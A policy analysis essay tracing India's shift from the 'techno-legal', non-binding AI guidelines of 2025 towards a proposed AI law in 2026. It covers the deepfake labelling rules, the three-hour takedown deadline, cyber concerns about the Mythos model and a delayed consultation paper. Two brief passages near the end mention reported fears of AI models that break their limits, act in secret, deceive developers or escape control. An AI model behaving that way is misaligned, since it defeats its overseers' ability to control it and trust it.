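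It also defined the techno-legal approach more precisely than Vaishnaw had, as building legal requirements into a system's design so that "digital architecture enforces what law requires". Its main example was DEPA, an Indian system in which a digital consent token controls who may use a person's data. Developers could adapt DEPA so that a model trains only on data that people have agreed to share. The committee admitted that this might reduce the model's performance and would do little to control the model after training.

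On this definition, the law comes first, because engineers need a requirement to build in. The committee told regulators to use such tools where policy measures already existed. In September, Vaishnaw had described nearly the reverse order, in which technology evolves first and regulation follows. The two approaches are compatible where a general law already exists, as with privacy. On 3 December, he told the Lok Sabha that anyone using a citizen's personal data would now need consent and a clearly defined purpose. Lokmat Times' *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law* reported the remark as covering AI. The approaches are harder to combine where the law is unclear, as it is on who must pay when an AI system causes harm.

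MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, was at least as reluctant to legislate. On 16 December he said that he was always inclined to avoid a new law or regulation, and that the government would introduce one for AI only if "absolutely necessary" (PTI, *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*, The Week, 2025).

Three days later Jitin Prasada, Vaishnaw's junior minister, gave the Rajya Sabha the government's clearest statement on an AI law that year, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). He said that under the guidelines "a new horizontal AI law is not required at this stage", meaning one that applies across sectors, and that this matched the government's overall approach. He also said that the guidelines did not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI. The guidelines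 are not binding, so any such limit has to come from the existing laws he cited.

### Who answers for the harm?

Prasada also acknowledged that the guidelines created no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies by statute. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, had already argued in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* that the government was relying on voluntary measures where it needed enforceable duties, above all for its own use of AI in welfare and policing. It pointed out that failed biometric matches can already cut people off from food rations. A bias audit might reveal that a system fails more often for one group, but someone who has lost her rations needs a right to challenge the decision and an official with the power to reverse it. The foundation also warned that technical tools are not neutral. A system that traces every piece of content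 to its maker can help the state watch its critics as well as catch forgers.

Amber Sinha, a technology policy writer, thought the document had noticeably little on liability. Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, noted that it was specific only about deepfakes, a subject Sinha called politically sensitive. Malhotra (2025) is not opposed to technical work, since she works at Digital Futures Lab, which is building one of the IndiaAI bias tools. In *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, she was more willing than Sinha to try voluntary commitments, but only with a competitive market, independent audits, mandatory incident reporting and a way for victims to get redress.

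Defenders of the guidelines reply that companies still have to obey existing law, and that regulators can make voluntary measures compulsory later, once they know which ones work. Mohanty has argued that the government can also encourage companies to comply, for instance by requiring them to adopt a voluntary framework before they can win public contracts or IndiaAI funding. That could influence firms that want government money, but it would not deter an anonymous forger or affect a company that sells only to private customers.

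The government has conceded part of the objection. In the Press Information Bureau's February 2026 explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, it accepted that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that the division of liability between developers, deployers and users was not clear enough. Better detectors would not fix either problem. The critics seem right about this, but their point supports specific amendments on liability and appeals at least as well as it supports one comprehensive AI law.

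### Davos and the Delhi summit

Vaishnaw made the argument again on 20 January 2026, at a World Economic Forum panel in Davos called "AI Power Play, No Referees", according to Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026). He sounded less hostile to legislation than he had in September. News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026) reported that he said regulation should not rely only on standalone laws and needed technical tools as well. The Manufacturing Frontier's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* quoted him as saying that deepfake detectors "must have accuracy that can stand scrutiny in courts". This is a much better test than "very high accuracy", and a detector like the ones in *BabelFake* would fail it. He said India was also developing tools to reduce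 bias and to make models unlearn material properly before businesses deployed them.

Three days later the Principal Scientific Adviser's office released a white paper on the techno-legal approach. According to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*, the approach combines basic legal safeguards and sector-specific rules with technical controls. Ajay Kumar Sood, the adviser, defended the idea of building "legal, technical, and institutional safeguards into AI systems by design", Asia Insurance Post reported. With law included again, the approach looks more like a view about how to make regulation work than an alternative to it.

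Vaishnaw applied the approach to copyright at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, in a conversation with Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American film studios. He asked whether "a simple regulation" could balance intellectual property and innovation and answered, "Probably not", according to Telecom Live's *India seeks global consensus on AI, IP & copyright protection* (2026). He said the balance would take new technical tools and consensus across different countries. In 2024 he had made consensus a condition of legislation. He also questioned whether training models on publicly available work was "the right way of rewarding the creators", according to Outlook Business' *We are measuring AI's positive and negative impact on society* (2026). Lokmat Times' *In talks with over 30 countries on technical and legal solutions*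 (2026) reported him saying that India was discussing such solutions to deepfakes with more than 30 countries.

In April 2024 Vaishnaw had wanted a law to secure creators' rights and share the proceeds. He still wanted creators to be paid. On the summit's second day he called for public policy that gave traditional media a fair share of revenue, according to exchange4media's *Ashwini Vaishnaw highlights revenue fairness for news creators* (2026). Provenance tools, which the guidelines committee had discussed, may help by showing that a developer trained a model on a particular newspaper's archive. Copyright law and any contracts between them determine whether the developer owes the newspaper anything, and how much.

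## Binding deepfake rules and the 2026 move towards an AI law

Vaishnaw was much more willing to bind companies by law over deepfakes than over copyright. At the NDTV World Summit in Delhi in October 2025, a month after he spoke of tilting towards innovation, he said India would "very soon" have regulations against deepfakes. They would have a technical part as well as a legal one, because AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" (NDTV, 2025). That month, MeitY released draft amendments to the IT Rules, which the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) describes as an attempt to curb deepfakes and misinformation online. The ministry issued the final version on 10 February 2026, and it took effect ten days later.

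MeitY could move this fast because the rules didn't need a new act of Parliament. Unlike the November 2025 guidelines, the rules are binding, and a platform that breaks them can lose its safe harbour.

In a speech on 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" and said that they were improving so quickly that people struggled to tell them from genuine recordings, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Much as in 2024, he was mainly concerned about the public believing false narratives, and less about the people whose faces and voices forgers use.

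### Labels and a three-hour deadline

The amended rules cover "synthetically generated information", which means sound or images, such as a cloned voice, made or altered by computer so that they could pass for a real person or event. The law firm Freshfields points out that the definition leaves out text. AI-written news stories therefore aren't covered, which is a large gap given Vaishnaw's worries about fake news, although platforms keep their older duties over unlawful text.

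Before an upload goes live, the platform must ask the user whether it is AI-made, check the answer and label the item if it is, according to the legal publisher SCC Online (2026). Synthetic material must also carry provenance markers, which are data embedded in the file that help trace its origin, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' note *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). Platforms must stop anyone from removing the labels and use technical safeguards to block illegal material. At least every three months, they must warn users that breaking a platform's rules can lead to immediate suspension, Bar and Bench (2026) reported.

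Checking the user's answer is hard because someone posting a forged confession by a candidate will say that it is genuine. The platform therefore needs a detector, and the detectors researchers have tested do poorly on unfamiliar fakes. The rules partly allow for this by requiring "reasonable and proportionate" technical steps and targeting platforms that knowingly allow prohibited synthetic content or fail to act on it. A platform shouldn't lose its safe harbour for missing a single fake, but a court may have to decide how accurate a detector must be before relying on it counts as reasonable. The rules also put the legal duty before the tools, as the guidelines committee had preferred.

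MeitY softened some of the draft. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026), another law firm's briefing, found that the final text clarified an ambiguous definition. LatestLaws (2026) reported that the text excludes routine editing, technical corrections, accessibility tools and good-faith academic use, so colour-correcting a wedding video doesn't make it synthetic. The ministry also dropped the October draft's requirement that labels cover at least a tenth of the picture, or the first tenth of a sound recording. The final rules only require a prominent label.

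The ministry was less accommodating about time, giving platforms ten days to prepare, which Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas called "an aggressive timeline". MeitY seems to have rushed too. Six days after the rules took effect, its *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected a passage that had cited India's code of criminal procedure and left out the penal code.

The new takedown deadline probably matters more than the labels. A platform now has three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after receiving a notice from a court or government authority, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). The shorter limits, which are two hours in some cases, apply to all content, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026), although some coverage described them as a rule about AI content. The deadlines in an amendment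 aimed at deepfakes therefore also cover ordinary photographs, cartoons and critical articles.

There is a good case for speed when someone forges a candidate's confession on the eve of a vote or puts a woman's face into a pornographic video, because much of the damage happens in the first few hours. But three hours is very little time to work out whether an order is lawful, especially if it arrives at one in the morning. Platforms will tend to delete first, because they lose almost nothing by wrongly removing a lawful post but risk their safe harbour by wrongly keeping an unlawful one. This is a serious harm to free speech, made worse because officials as well as judges can issue the orders. The old limit gave a company's lawyers at least one working day on most days of the week. The government could have kept it for content that isn't synthetic, because the argument about deepfakes doesn't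 justify shortening it there.

Labels also bother people who use AI honestly. Prateek Mehta, a digital artist in Mumbai, told the German broadcaster DW that labelling every piece "feels like a straightjacket" and slows the creative process. The rules require less than Mehta fears, since stylised work that nobody would mistake for a real person or event falls outside their definition, though a cautious platform may label it anyway. The government has also proposed going further by requiring clear and continuous labels, according to the trade publication exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026).

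### "A requirement for a new law"

Amending the IT Rules has limited reach because the rules mostly govern intermediaries. A company that builds a lending model and sells it to a bank, for example, isn't an intermediary.

Vaishnaw's first call for new legislation in 2026 was about cybersecurity, not a general AI law. On 20 February, the day the deepfake rules took effect, he told the AI Impact Summit that India had to create "a new legal framework for cybersecurity" and that government and industry needed to work together against the threats (Deccan Herald, 2026).

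By April the government was worried about Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model from the American company Anthropic that can find weaknesses in software. Vaishnaw and the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met banks and regulators to discuss what attackers might do with such models, although no attack had occurred, according to the OECD's *Indian Government Urges Banks to Prepare for AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). Most of the coverage quoted Sitharaman. "A new challenge has come in the name of Mythos," she said, as quoted in The Week's *From Nirmala Sitharaman to Ashwini Vaishnaw, why India is running scared* (2026). The magazine found no safeguard in place apart from a panel led by public sector banks.

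In May, Indian companies were testing some of the country's most sensitive financial and government software to see how it would stand up to Mythos. *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) attributes the details to officials who asked not to be named. Infosys, one of the companies involved, was trying to develop patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software.

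Vaishnaw supported an AI-specific law in an interview with PTI in the second week of June. He said the government had done "certain things" under the IT Act, but "there is a requirement for a new law" because the world of AI was very different from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the act. According to exchange4media, he said the government was discussing this with industry and wanted a balance in which "innovation keeps happening, while our citizens remain safe". He was giving his own view ("I do think") and did not announce a bill.

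According to IAPP (2026), the interview seemed to contradict the government's earlier stance, and the new provisions might end up in the long-planned overhaul of the IT Act. That would be a smaller change than a standalone AI act. Scepticism was also reasonable, because Vaishnaw had promised AI legislation in April 2024 and never brought it to Parliament.

S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, also changed his position, which is better evidence that the ministry was serious. In December 2025 he had wanted a new law only if "absolutely necessary". By early July he said existing laws had dealt with the first challenges from AI but India might need a dedicated law as the risks evolved, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026). On 9 July he said the government would open discussions with different groups and begin drafting AI regulation.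 IAPP (2026) saw this as more than a routine consultation, and thought the government was testing whether largely technology-neutral laws could handle risks specific to AI.

### Two speeches in October

Vaishnaw said on 8 October that it was time for India to have a regulatory framework for AI and that a consultation paper would come out within a month. He was speaking at the Indian launch of the *World Development Report 2026*, which is about AI. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, described it as a draft paper. Hindustan Times (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, reported that the paper would lay the foundation of a techno-legal framework.

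"I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper," he said. The wording was odd, since Krishnan had said three months earlier that drafting would begin. It may have been just a manner of speaking, but it suggests that the paper was not close to finished.

He said the paper's most important subject would be the safe use of AI. The harms he named were deepfakes, cyberattacks, psychological disorders and "user harm", the phrase his former junior minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar had used in 2023. It is unclear from the coverage what he meant by psychological disorders, though he may have been thinking of the effect of chatbots on vulnerable people. He also wanted the paper to cover training in new skills and to ensure that no section of society was left behind. Those aims are reasonable, but they are mostly matters for public spending rather than for a law regulating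 companies.

He was vaguer about what companies would have to do. "The industry has to take the primary responsibility," he said of these risks. This could mean that the law will make developers liable for harm their systems cause, or that companies should regulate themselves and the state should step in only when they fail. In 2024 Vaishnaw had found self-regulation insufficient, which suggests he meant legal liability, but he did not repeat that view in October. The deepfake rules, by comparison, give platforms specific tasks and a deadline.

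On 23 October Vaishnaw returned to the NDTV World Summit, where he had promised the deepfake rules a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported that he said AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law. He still offered no draft duties but named banking, insurance, finance, manufacturing and services as sectors adopting AI rapidly, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He said only that he expected the consultation paper in the "coming weeks", a looser timeline than the deadline he had set a fortnight before.

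He also urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. He presumably counts India among them. In January he had rejected the International Monetary Fund's description of India as a "second-tier" AI economy, citing a Stanford University study (Patel, 2026, *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says*).

### Severe risks from advanced models

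Vaishnaw came closest to the more extreme fears about AI when he told the summit that it must always remain under human control and that human safety had to come first. Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a Telugu newspaper report, connected his remarks to worldwide alarm over models that break the limits placed on them and act in secret, and added that the heads of AI companies were themselves asking governments for strict laws. The report did not attribute that connection to Vaishnaw.

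In the coverage of his June and October remarks, Vaishnaw does not discuss models that deceive their developers, escape their control or could help someone make a biological weapon. He also does not propose separate duties for the developers of the most powerful models. A principle of human control could lead to such duties, but it could equally mean only that a bank employee has to approve each loan decision.

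Some analysts would consider his priorities sensible. Several told CNA (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026) that wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern in India than an existential threat, because the country is not at the frontier of AI development. That fairly describes how most Indians will encounter AI, but Mythos showed that a country can face a serious risk from a frontier model it didn't build. Cybersecurity is also the one severe risk that Vaishnaw names, though he doesn't say whether he has powerful models or ordinary fraud in mind.

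### Why he changed his mind

He still held that the government needs technical tools as well as laws. "AI and other technologies cannot be regulated by law alone," he said on 8 October, and claimed the government had always maintained this. He had said something similar to NDTV's audience in 2025, when explaining how India differed from the European Union. His statement is compatible with India having an AI law or not having one. He also continued to promote the industry. In the speech that promised a paper on safety, he said the government expected to need 10,000 more of the specialised chips that run AI and would start with a tender for 5,000.

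Vaishnaw's view of existing law changed. In December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not need a cross-sector AI law at that stage, but six months later Vaishnaw said it needed a new law. His tone on innovation may also have changed slightly, since in June he spoke of balancing it with regulation and did not repeat his 2025 tilt towards innovation.

EconoTimes noted that he did not say what had prompted the change, so any explanation is an inference. In June he pointed to the age of the IT Act, which is a good reason for a new law because the act's rules for intermediaries fit many AI companies badly. The act's age can't explain the timing, though, because it was already old in December 2025. In October he said that AI's risks had crossed a threshold, but he did not say what had increased them.

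Mythos is the most plausible cause. Vaishnaw was discussing it with the banks less than two months before the interview, the tests of Indian software came in between, and he and Krishnan have both linked new legislation to new risks. The main evidence against this is that Vaishnaw did not mention Mythos in the quoted parts of the interview. An Indian law would also do little to stop a foreign criminal who uses a foreign model. It could make banks fix known flaws and report attacks, but India could probably require that through its financial regulators or the cybersecurity framework Vaishnaw had called for in February.

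Public alarm about AI models breaking their limits may explain his stronger language in October, but it is less likely to have caused the original change, since he had already called for a law in June. The government may also have found that each new problem required another amendment to rules written for social media platforms. The deepfake rules took four months to go from draft to final text and still covered only sound and images.

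### The missing paper

Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper within a month, but the deadline passed in early November without one. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to those developments, and put it in the context of global concerns over AI and encryption, the technique that protects bank transfers and private messages. India therefore had neither an AI bill nor an official list of questions about what one should contain.

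MeitY's reason for the delay suggests that officials are now thinking about the most capable models, which Vaishnaw had mostly left out of his speeches. If they have concluded that AI threatens the encryption Indian banks depend on, they would have had to rewrite much of a paper that was mainly about deepfakes and user harm.

But a consultation paper is meant to collect views on unsettled questions, so the ministry could have published one and acknowledged in it that its thinking on advanced models was incomplete. Those models will have changed again by the time it finishes a new draft, so if their progress is a good reason to wait in December, it will probably still be one in March.
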